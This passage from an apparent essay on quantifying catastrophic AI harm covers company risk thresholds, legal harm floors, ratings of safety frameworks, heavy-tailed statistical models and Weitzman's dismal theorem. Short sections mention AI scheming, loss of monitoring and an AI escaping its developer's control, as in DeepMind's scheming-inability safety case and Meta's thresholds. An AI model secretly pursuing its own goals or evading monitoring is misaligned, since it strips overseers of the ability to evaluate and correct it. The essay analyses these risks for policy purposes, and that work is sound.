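Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical under its cybersecurity threshold, because the company judged that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August, when the evidence was still preliminary, OpenAI had already paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. The Hugging Face breach contributed to those decisions, so the threshold does not alone explain them. But the episode suggests that a company can act on a capability without first estimating how many people it might kill.

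In September 2026, Google introduced tracked levels below its existing critical ones, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses weapons risks from a new model against both sets of levels. The new levels give earlier warning, but they cannot distinguish a terrible outcome from a worse one, because they all lie below the critical levels.

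Meta comes closer to dealing with unbounded harm. A model can reach its highest threshold, also called critical, by introducing new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". Under this rule, not knowing the upper limit of a harm is a reason for more caution, whereas on most scales it has no effect. Meta then allows development to continue only once its risk assessments are complete and safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. A risk with no known bound seems hard to assess completely, so in practice the rule might amount to a ban on further development, or Meta might accept a weaker standard for what counts as complete.

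For loss of control, Meta treats two failures as catastrophic outcomes in themselves instead of measuring harm: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta reasons that many of the eventual harms are unforeseeable, while the controls that would have to fail first are known and testable. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This approach can cover disempowerment without deaths, but it depends entirely on that assumption, and it treats two failures with very different consequences the same way.

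Meta and OpenAI also limit their frameworks to harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that a catastrophe might unfold gradually or be partly reversible, but leaves such cases to its other safety processes.

### What a floor is good for

A minimum level of harm works well as a trigger for legal duties. After an accident, a court can count the dead and hear evidence on the cost of the damage. It does not need to decide whether extinction would cost $550 trillion or $80,000 trillion, because both figures are far above the $1 billion minimum. The minimum therefore covers the worst imaginable outcomes even though nobody has measured them.

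A floor also has a statistical advantage, because the chance that a harm exceeds it can be estimated without knowing the most uncertain part of the distribution. In the earlier example of a power law with a tail index of 0.5 and a smallest event of one death, the average depended heavily on the ceiling. But the chance that an event kills more than 50 people is 1/√50, or about 14%, under either ceiling.

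However, the legal definitions are less exact than their numerical thresholds make them seem. SB 53 counts a risk only if it is "foreseeable and material", but doesn't specify how probable the risk must be. Lawyers could agree that an engineered pandemic would kill more than 50 people and still disagree about whether a one-in-100,000 chance of causing one is material.

A floor also does not help set priorities among the risks above it. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of causing an accident above the legal floor. Any such accident would kill 60 people if the first model caused it. If the second model caused it, there would be a 99% chance that it killed 60 people and a 1% chance that it killed everyone. Expected deaths are 0.6 for the first model and about 800,000 for the second, yet both developers have the same duties to publish a framework, assess the risk and report incidents.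 The second developer's obligations would stay the same even if it eliminated the chance of extinction. If the first developer limited its accident to 50 deaths, the risk would no longer meet the definition.

California caps the fine for a developer that breaks its own published framework at $1 million per violation. Victims of an accident could still sue for compensation under ordinary liability law, but the threat of lawsuits does not deter developers from risking a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue.

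California enforces frameworks that the companies write themselves, and how easily it can do so depends largely on how specific they are. A court can hold a developer to a numerical limit more easily than to a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The most detailed check so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), found very few such limits. It scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion has a published score, with reasons and relevant quotations. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

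Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues wanted each developer to state the greatest risk it would accept, in both probability and severity, but mostly found words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Even OpenAI's definition of severe harm meets only half of that standard, because it specifies how large a harm has to be but not how probable it may become before the company stops.

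They give two reasons for wanting an explicit tolerance. Without one, a company still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot see that level. An explicit figure also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions and complained that readers could not tell a sensible adjustment from a lowering of standards without a log of changes. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up comparison with each revision. Its current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

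The scores measure whether a commitment appears on paper, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. The team acknowledges that scoring involves judgement. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the co-authors, so a company with a different but defensible approach would lose points. The assessment dates from December 2025, so it does not cover the later revisions by Anthropic and Google. These limitations give little reason to doubt the poor results on risk tolerance, because a numerical limit is easy to recognise.

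### Whether companies should define severe harm at all

Google DeepMind's reason for leaving severity undefined deserves serious consideration. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe are not its employees or shareholders. A company that decides how many deaths count as severe is setting the standard for its own conduct, and would have an interest in choosing a high number. Some harms are also hard to count, as the mismatched columns of the research scales showed, and elected governments have a better claim than an AI company to put a dollar value on damage to democracy.

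*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the most direct reply. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They accepted that society has no consensus on what severe harm is, and concluded that DeepMind therefore had to explain what scale of harm its argument covered, since nobody could review the claim otherwise.

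The reviewers have the stronger argument, because only DeepMind can know what it meant by "severe harm" when it wrote that its model could not cause it. Society may well be the right judge of how much harm is tolerable, but that is a separate question, and DeepMind could state a figure for its own claim without answering it. Legislators in two states have also now supplied a number that any company can use, as OpenAI did. DeepMind has a partial excuse, since the safety case may have been exploratory research. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had relied on it when deciding to deploy the model.

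The reviewers adopted their own working definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The range for deaths is awkward because a minimum should be one number, but the definition was enough to test the argument.

DeepMind's argument depended on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company reasoned that an AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. The reviewers offered two accidents that involved no stealth as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders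 to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Whether these examples refute the premise depends on the missing definition. Losses from the CrowdStrike failure exceed the reviewers' floor of $1 billion, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half of it. The Knight Capital loss is tiny compared with OpenAI's floor of hundreds of billions of dollars, and the British losses from CrowdStrike are only about a hundredth of that floor. DeepMind could reply that it meant far worse harms, and nobody outside the company could check.

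## Estimating expected harm when the tail is heavy

An estimate of expected harm, unlike a legal minimum, depends on how much worse than that minimum a disaster could get. If the tail is heavy, the historical record may contain none of the events that contribute most to expected harm, so the analyst has to make assumptions about that part of the distribution.

### A worked example with a truncated tail

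Insurers usually model damage in two parts, the number of harmful events and the size of each. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply the simplest version, the compound Poisson model, to catastrophes caused by AI. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and the size of each comes independently from the same distribution:

total harm by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

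N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are their sizes. The expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by the mean size. A heavy tail makes the mean size very hard to estimate.

Suppose the sizes follow a power law that starts at a smallest event L. The probability that an event exceeds x, known as the survival function, is:

S(x) = (L/x)^α

This is a Pareto distribution. The simplest way to keep its mean finite when α is 1 or less is to truncate it, which means cutting it off at a ceiling H and scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, gives the resulting formulas, which hold for any positive α except that the second needs α ≠ 1:

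S(x) = [(L/x)^α − (L/H)^α] / [1 − (L/H)^α]

mean = [αL/(1 − α)] × [(H/L)^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − (L/H)^α]

For events that kill at least 1,000 people, with an α of 0.8 and a ceiling of 8 billion, the first bracket in the mean is 4,000. H/L is 8 million, which raised to the power 0.2 is about 24.02, and subtracting 1 gives 23.02. The last bracket is almost exactly 1. The mean is therefore about 4,000 × 23.02, or 92,000 deaths per event. If one such event happened every two years on average, the expected toll would be 46,000 deaths a year.

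Half of these events kill fewer than 2,400 people. The 0.4% that kill more than a million supply about 87% of the mean.

| Deaths in the event | Share of events | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 million | 99.6% | 13% |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 0.4% | 51.5% |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 0.001% | 35.5% |

Lowering the ceiling tenfold, to 800 million deaths, cuts the mean to about 57,000, even though fewer than one in 60,000 events under the original ceiling would exceed the new one. The mean depends even more on the tail index, α. With the original ceiling, it is 272,000 when α is 0.7 and 35,000 when α is 0.9.

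### Why the average of past events misleads

Suppose a historian has a perfect record of 100 events from this distribution. There is a two-thirds chance that none of them killed more than a million people. Such records average about 12,000 deaths per event, roughly an eighth of the true mean. But if one of the 100 events killed 100 million people, the average would be over a million, more than ten times too high. The sample mean is usually far too low and occasionally far too high, and the historian cannot tell which from the record.

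Collecting more data improves the estimate very slowly. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that the law of large numbers fails when the mean is infinite, so the sample mean grows without limit as data accumulate. With a ceiling on harm, the sample mean eventually converges, but in the worked example the historian would need about 1.5 million events to get the standard error down to 10% of the mean, and human history does not contain that many disasters with a thousand deaths each.

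### The dual distribution and the shadow mean

A better approach is to estimate the shape of the tail from the large events on record and calculate the mean from that shape. But the standard statistical tools for power-law tails assume a quantity with no upper limit, and the number of deaths has one. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) proposed a way around this problem in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*.

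Their method starts with a harm Y that lies between a minimum L and a ceiling H, such as the world's population. A logarithmic transformation then turns Y into a "dual" variable Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

For harms far below the ceiling, Z is almost the same as Y. With a ceiling of 7.7 billion, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths give a Z of 138.7 million. As Y approaches the ceiling, Z grows much faster than Y. Z is 5.3 billion if half the population dies, 35 billion if 99% die, and infinite if everyone dies.

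Next, the analyst picks a high threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of Z above it:

P(Z > z, given that Z > u) = [1 + ξ(z − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The shape parameter ξ is 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail, and σ sets the scale. Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved that the tails of a very wide class of distributions approach the generalized Pareto form above a high enough threshold u. The analyst can therefore ignore the shape of the distribution below u when fitting the tail.

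If ξ comes out at 1 or more, the mean of Z is infinite. That does no damage, because Z is only a mathematical device. The last step converts Z back into Y. Every value of Z corresponds to a harm below H, so the mean of Y is finite:

mean of Y above u = u + (H − u) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1 − α, k), where k = ασ/H

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which most statistical software can calculate. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean, because nobody can see it directly in the data.

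The paper compares the dual distribution with two cruder methods. One is the hard truncation used in the worked example. The other piles the excess probability up at the ceiling H by counting every larger event as exactly H, as a top category does. For the worked example, hard truncation gives 92,000 deaths, the dual distribution about 106,000 and piling about 116,000.

Taleb and Cirillo prefer their transformation because it is smooth, with no sudden drop in probability to zero. They also expected hard truncation to give a higher mean when α is below 1, but Corral, a physicist, showed that it gives a lower one. Truncation spreads the excess probability over events of every size, most of them small, whereas the transformation puts it in a narrow band just below the ceiling H. The probability density becomes infinite at H. For epidemics, this makes a disease that kills nearly everyone more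 likely than one that kills most people, which Corral sees no physical reason to believe.

### What the records of wars and pandemics show

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each. They scaled each toll to the modern world population, which greatly increases the tolls of ancient wars. One common estimate of deaths in China's eighth-century An Lushan rebellion, for example, rises from 13 million to about 390 million. They concede that the 13 million figure could be ten times too high.

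Above a threshold of 145,000 casualties, they estimated ξ at 1.59 (standard error 0.13), which corresponds to an α of about 0.63. The shadow mean above the threshold was 36.9 million casualties, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. At other thresholds, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the sample mean.

Raising the ceiling from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased the shadow mean by only 9%, and Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the exact ceiling hardly matters. This is fair for deaths, because estimates of the world's population are accurate to within a few per cent. But the mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−α), where H is the ceiling, and the ceiling in dollars is very uncertain. The two valuations of extinction discussed earlier were $550 trillion and $80,000 trillion. With the same tail index, switching from the lower to the higher would raise the mean about sixfold.

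In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. They fitted the tail to the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and estimated a ξ of 1.62, or an α of about 0.62. For these large epidemics, they reported a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million.

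To test the result, Cirillo and Taleb created 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with between one and seven epidemics missing. The estimates of ξ from these copies consistently pointed to an infinite mean. But the standard error from the original data was 0.52, much larger than the spread of those estimates. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, so it includes values of ξ for which the mean is finite. They acknowledge this possibility in a footnote.

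The shadow mean of 20.1 million also appears to be too low by the paper's own formula. With the fitted scale σ of about 1.17 million, the mean above the threshold is roughly 57 million. Getting close to 20.1 million requires a much smaller scale of about 212,000, which describes all 72 epidemics together. If this is an error, correcting it strengthens the claim that the sample mean understates the danger, since the shadow mean would be four times the sample mean. The discrepancy also shows how much the estimate can change without any change in the data.

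### Criticism of the pandemic estimates

Corral objected separately to the evidence for a power law and to the shadow mean. His earlier paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has a heavy tail, but the tail eventually falls faster than any power law and the distribution's mean is finite.

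A log-normal distribution fit the death tolls of all 72 epidemics well. A power law adequately described the 21 largest, but when Corral included smaller ones, a statistical test rejected it in favour of the log-normal. The estimated tail index also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000, and exceeded 1 at the highest thresholds. A true power law would give roughly the same index throughout. Simulated log-normal data showed the same rise, and also passed the graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean.

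The data are poor. Most come from a Wikipedia list that includes only the Black Death between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and 1485. Corral easily found ten Spanish epidemics that the list omits, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb removed events at random, which shows how much the result depends on particular epidemics but cannot correct a record already biased towards the largest ones.

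Large epidemics are not safe to ignore even if their death tolls follow a log-normal distribution, which is supposed to be the milder alternative to a power law. Corral used that distribution to calculate the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people, and got 109 million deaths. The 18 such epidemics on record killed an average of 21 million, and he found the larger figure exaggerated. He also described a mechanism that could produce a power law. If societies respond to a growing epidemic until each patient infects about one other person, a simple model of contagion has a tail index of 0.5.

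The second objection applies even if the power law is correct. In his 2024 paper, Corral kept a tail index of about 0.62 and a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, and changed only the distribution's behaviour near that ceiling. The table gives the mean death toll of epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people.

| Treatment of the largest epidemics | Mean deaths |
|---|---|
| Excess piled up at the ceiling | 29.9 million |
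| Dual distribution | 26.5 million |
| Hard truncation | 18.3 million |
| Exponential fade with a scale of 800 million deaths | 6.6 million |
| Exponential fade with a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |

The highest mean is eleven times the lowest, and the historical data cannot show which is right. The first three models differ noticeably only above a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of containing one that large. Corral favours a gradual fade on physical grounds, because epidemics tend to die out long before they reach everyone. But he concludes that calculating the mean is pointless with so little data and that people should assess the risk in other ways, such as by the probability of exceeding a given death toll.

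Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that a pilot is better off knowing that the plane is defective than flying with a faulty instrument. By that standard, the shadow mean is useful mainly as a warning that the sample mean may be much too low. It is a weak estimate of expected deaths because it depends on a part of the curve with no observations.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

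Banks and insurers use two standard measures of extreme loss. Value-at-risk at the 99% level is the loss that only the worst 1% of cases exceed. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss within that worst 1%.

In the worked example, the 99% value-at-risk is about 316,000 deaths, and it changes by less than 1% when the ceiling drops from 8 billion to 800 million. This stability makes it easy to estimate, but it arises only because the measure doesn't depend on how severe events past the cut-off are. It would still be about 316,000 if every event in the worst 1% killed the entire human population. A developer that relied on it would have the same problem as with the top category of a severity scale, which doesn't distinguish between harms above its threshold.

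Expected shortfall does count those events, so it depends on the ceiling. It is 8.3 million deaths with a ceiling of 8 billion and 4.8 million with a ceiling of 800 million. Without a ceiling, it is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. Switching to expected shortfall therefore includes the catastrophes but makes the estimate unstable.

Infinite-mean losses also undermine the basic premise of insurance, that sharing risks makes everyone safer. Chen and Wang review proofs that for independent Pareto losses with an α of 1 or less, sharing makes a large loss more likely for each participant. Suppose two insurers with an α of 0.8 each take half of the other's risk. An event must now be twice as big to cost either insurer a given large sum, which makes such events 1.74 times rarer. But each insurer is now exposed to two sources of them, so its chance of a very large loss rises by about 15% (2/1.74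 ≈ 1.15). With ten insurers, the increase is 58%.

If losses have a ceiling, sharing them becomes worthwhile again once the pool is large enough for every member to survive its share of the worst case. Losses from AI may also hit many companies at once, because so many rely on the same few suppliers. The insurance broker Aon has warned that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses for insurers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

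### Borrowing a tail index for AI

There are no recorded AI catastrophes to fit a distribution to, but an analyst could borrow a tail index from a field with a longer history. Chen and Wang collect many published estimates, and the table shows how some of them would change the result of the worked example, which has a minimum of 1,000 deaths and a ceiling of 8 billion.

| Source of the tail index | α | Mean deaths in the worked example |
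|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 864,000 to 272,000 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 864,000 to 272,000 |
| Costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta | 0.85 | 56,000 |
| Banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures | 0.7 to 1.2 | 272,000 to 5,800 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | 864,000 to 3,000 |

The choice of field can change the estimate by a factor of almost 300. All the indices in the table describe financial losses, so using them for deaths at all is a large assumption.

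The cyber estimates are the most relevant because they come from real losses, and because attackers who use AI target the same networks and companies as other attackers. An insurer can reasonably expect losses from AI-assisted attacks to be heavy-tailed too. But α may not stay between 0.6 and 0.7, since AI could make large attacks more common relative to small ones, or could help defenders contain them.

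The analogy is much weaker for loss of control, because a capable AI system might adapt to the people trying to limit the damage, unlike a reactor or an earthquake fault. Two general reasons to expect a heavy tail are that software can be copied quickly and that failures can spread through networks, much as infections spread through a population. But these are arguments about mechanism, and no data on AI support a particular tail index or show that the tail follows a power law.

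### Asking experts about the tail

Expert judgement can fill part of the gap, provided the questions cover more than one size of harm. A power law has a constant slope on logarithmic axes, so two probabilities are enough to calculate it:

α = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(x₂/x₁)

Suppose an expert estimates a 10% chance that AI causes more than 1 million deaths and a 1% chance that it causes more than 100 million. The implied tail exponent α is 0.5. If the second estimate is 0.1% instead, α is 1. With a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, events above 1 million deaths contribute about 9 million expected deaths in the first case and 0.9 million in the second. Experts on AI routinely disagree by a factor of ten about such small probabilities, and in this example a tenfold change in the second estimate changes the expected harm by about the same factor.

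The survey by Saeri and colleagues does not contain enough information to estimate a tail index, because its experts gave a single probability for all harms above a million deaths. One more question, about harms above 100 million deaths, would have allowed a rough estimate, though it would reflect the experts' opinions rather than the behaviour of AI. Averaging the estimates of experts who disagree about the tail also makes the combined tail heavier, an effect central to Weitzman's dismal theorem.

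### Insurers' scenario exercises

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise in which the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the amount of explosive, the speed and direction of the wind, and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

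Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar process for AI, which they call dark speculation. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process so that fewer possible catastrophes go unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. They also want the stories to include the causes of each disaster and what might have limited it, because detail makes an implausible story easier to spot.

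The method addresses a weakness of historical data, which cannot include a kind of disaster that has never occurred. Its cost estimates are likely to be better than its probability estimates. An insurer knows which buildings it covers in Atlanta, but it has no comparable records for estimating how often an AI system will escape its developer's control. The Atlanta exercise avoided this problem by covering only losses.

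The estimate also excludes any harm worse than the worst scenario on the list. In the worked example, a team that stopped at a million deaths would miss most of the expected harm, however carefully the underwriters priced the rest. The simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' loss model has a related limitation because it gives losses an exponential distribution, which is easy to calculate with but thin-tailed. They later use a more general model, but the choice of distribution is still an assumption.

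The Bank of England is considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, Rees (2026) reported in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*. Claims data may take longer to arrive. Swift (2026) reported in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* that existing insurance products will probably absorb the first few large AI losses, which could make them hard to distinguish from other claims.

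Even good claims data would cover only part of the harm, because policies and reinsurance contracts almost always cap what an insurer pays, and an insurer can lose no more than its own capital. Its estimates can therefore be accurate for its own business but leave out nearly all the harm of an extreme event. An insurer that would go bankrupt after losing $50 billion has no commercial reason to estimate whether the total damage would be $1 trillion or $500 trillion.

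## Weitzman's dismal theorem, step by step

When a government uses cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing a global catastrophe, it has to weigh every possible loss by its probability. It can't stop counting losses at the limit of its own capital, as an insurer can. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that this calculation can break down when people have only finite data on how bad things could get.

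In the earlier examples with deaths, the mean was infinite only if the tail index was 1 or less. The dismal theorem has no such cut-off, because Weitzman measured harm by the welfare people lose as their consumption collapses. On that measure, any power-law tail in the logarithm of consumption makes the expected harm infinite.

### The price of a guaranteed unit of consumption

The model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Present consumption is set at 1. Future consumption, C, already takes account of all damage from climate change, so a C of 0.5 means that people are half as well off as today. One representative person stands for everybody and gets the following utility from consumption:

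U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

The value of a little extra consumption is the slope of this curve, C^(−η). Weitzman considers an η of 2 plausible. An extra unit is then worth four times as much to someone with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone with 1% of it. Because η is the same at every level of consumption, economists call this constant relative risk aversion.

Weitzman then asks how much the person would give up today for one extra unit of consumption in the future, guaranteed whatever happens. The guarantee is worth most in the worst futures, so its price shows how heavily those futures weigh on the decision. With Y = ln C, the price is:

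E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here β is a discount for time, between 0 and 1, and f(y) is the probability density of Y. If Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the integral has a simple solution:

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

Without discounting or average growth (β = 1 and μ = 0), and with an η of 2, the price is exp(2s²). This is about 1.65 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, and almost 3,000 when s is 2. The price is always finite, but it rises very fast with the spread s. Economists have used formulas like this in thousands of papers, usually as if they knew s.

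### What happens when the spread is unknown

Suppose the person knows μ but has to estimate s from n independent observations of Y. Weitzman loosely compares each observation to the finding of one scientific or economic study. Let v be the average squared distance of the observations from μ. Bayes' rule multiplies the person's prior belief about s by the likelihood of the data (∝ means "is proportional to"):

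prior ∝ 1/s^k

likelihood ∝ (1/sⁿ) × exp(−nv/2s²)

updated belief ∝ (1/s^(n+k)) × exp(−nv/2s²)

Setting k = 1 is the standard choice for someone who starts with no idea of the scale. A larger k gives big values of s less weight from the outset.

When s is very large, the exponential factor is close to 1, so the updated belief falls only as fast as 1/s^(n+k). More data make a huge spread less probable, but no finite amount of data rules it out. To predict Y, the person has to average the normal distribution over every possible s, which gives a different distribution:

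f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

This is a Student-t distribution. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, an earlier version of the article, works through the case where k is 1. The distribution then has n degrees of freedom, and the probability that Y falls more than x below its mean is proportional to 1/xⁿ when x is large. (The 2009 article gives the general number of degrees of freedom as n + k, which is one too many by its own formula. The theorem does not depend on it.)

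A Student-t distribution looks much like a normal one in the middle but has much fatter tails. Suppose the mean is zero. If the person knows that the standard deviation, s, is 0.5, the chance that consumption falls to about 1% of today's level is roughly 1 in 10²⁰. If the person has instead estimated s as 0.5 from 20 observations, the chance is 1 in 170 million. With ten observations it is 1 in 600,000, and with four it is 1 in 2,600.

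The price multiplies these probabilities by the value of consumption. At a distance x below the mean, the probability density falls like 1/x^(n+1), while the value of an extra unit grows like e^(ηx). An exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, so the integral has no finite value:

E[M] = ∞ for every finite n

The formula for a known spread leads to the same result. The price for each s was exp(2s²), and the person now must average those prices with weights that fall only as fast as a power of s.

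The economist John Geweke had found this problem eight years earlier, in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001). According to *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* by Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), Geweke showed that expected utility does not exist if log consumption follows a Student-t distribution. It can also fail to exist if log consumption is normal but people have to learn its parameters from data. Geweke concluded that the theory is fragile, since statisticians can often barely tell two distributions apart even though one may give a finite answer and the other none. Ñíguez and colleagues respond with a flexible family of distributions for which expected utility always exists.

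Weitzman credited Geweke with the first example of this kind but drew a different lesson from it. He thought that if ordinary statistical inference makes the price grow without bound, the usual formulas might be missing something about catastrophes.

### The lowest possible consumption

Nobody can base a budget on an infinite price, so Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below some positive level D, for "death". To connect D with something economists have measured, he imagined a person who dies if consumption drops to D and whose utility is then zero:

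U(C; D) = [C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)] / (1 − η) for C above D

Let A(q) be the extra consumption that this person would demand for accepting a probability q of death. The deal has to leave expected utility unchanged:

(1 − q) × U(1 + A(q); D) = U(1; D)

The parameter λ is the rate at which the required compensation rises with q when q is very small. Differentiating the equation at q = 0, where the value of an extra unit of consumption is 1, gives λ, and rearranging gives D:

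λ = U(1; D) = [D^(1−η) − 1] / (η − 1)

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

For an individual, λ is the value of a statistical life divided by consumption. Someone who consumes $50,000 a year and wants $500 for taking a 1-in-10,000 risk of death has a λ of 100. Weitzman's rough figure from surveys of the evidence is also 100. If η is 2, a λ of 100 gives a D of 1/101, or about 0.01.

Weitzman wanted λ to represent the much larger value of civilisation, or even of all life on Earth. He presumed that λ would therefore be much higher, and used 1,000 as an example, which gives a D of about 0.001. He did not measure λ, and doubted that anyone could estimate it more precisely than to within a factor of ten.

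The formula also requires η to be above 1. If η were 0.5, λ could never exceed 2, so people would value their lives at no more than twice their consumption. Observed behaviour implies a much higher value.

### How the ceiling determines the answer

D caps severity by setting a minimum level of consumption. With a λ of 100, the worst possible outcome is a loss of 99% of consumption, and with a λ of 1,000, a loss of 99.9%. The 2009 article treats any consumption below D as if it were exactly D, like the top category of a severity scale. The 2007 version left those outcomes out of the price, but the theorem holds in both versions.

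Losses of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same as percentages. To see how much the difference matters, suppose that η is 2 and that the tail of log consumption has an exponent of 4, which corresponds to four observations. Outcomes at the ceiling contribute the value of an extra unit there, D^(−2), multiplied by the probability of reaching the ceiling.

Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 increases the value from 101² to 1,001², a factor of 98. The logarithmic distance from today's consumption to D grows from 4.6 to 6.9, a factor of 1.5. Since 1.5⁴ is about 5, the probability falls to about a fifth of its previous level. The contribution therefore rises by a factor of about 20, although the data have not changed.

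By comparison, a discount rate of 1% a year, which economists have fiercely debated for climate change, reduces the price by a factor of about 7.5 over two centuries. This is why Weitzman suggested that the debate about discounting may matter less than how bad a catastrophe could be.

A second calculation, based on an example of Weitzman's, shows the same dependence without any heavy tail. Suppose that the probability q of a catastrophe that ends all life is known to be 0.5%, and that people can pay to eliminate it. With an η of 2, the largest share of consumption they would give up is:

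share = λq / (1 + λq)

With a λ of 1,000, that is 83%, the figure Weitzman reports. It would be 33% with a λ of 100 and 98% with a λ of 10,000. A budget set using this model would therefore depend largely on the choice of λ.

### The theorem and its uneven convergence

The full theorem covers far more than the normal distribution. Weitzman writes log consumption as Y = μ + sZ, where Z is a random variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Z can have almost any distribution with a positive density around zero and a thin lower tail. For any n and any k, the price then has the following limit:

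E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞

Z can even have a strict lower limit. If Z is uniform, for example, it cannot fall below −√3, so consumption cannot fall below e^(μ−√3s). A person who knew s would know the worst case, but s is unknown, and a large enough s makes the worst case arbitrarily bad. Weitzman's proof fixes a negative value of Z, z′, and lets s grow. Because z′ is negative, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially, like e^(−ηz′s), while the probability the person assigns to such a large s falls only like a power of s. The mathematics behind the claim that the tail always becomes a power law comes from Michael Schwarz's 1999 doctoral thesis at Stanford.

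Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of heavy tails in environmental economics, summarise the assumptions as four conditions:

- Relative risk aversion is positive.
- Log consumption has the form μ + sZ.
- The scale s is uncertain, with a power-law prior.
- Only a finite number of observations are available to estimate it.

The utility function does not need a constant η, but its risk aversion must stay above some positive number however low consumption falls. The power-law prior also restricts the theorem, because a prior that falls faster than any power of s would keep the price finite. Weitzman points out, though, that the price would then depend on exactly how fast the prior falls. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, argues that few real situations meet the theorem's conditions.

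The table shows how the amount of data and the ceiling interact. It continues the example, with average growth of zero, a sample standard deviation of 0.5 and η of 2. Each entry is the part of the price that comes from outcomes at the ceiling. The entire price would be 1.65 if the person knew the spread.

| λ | Lowest consumption, D | 4 observations | 10 observations | 20 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
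| 100 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.00006 |
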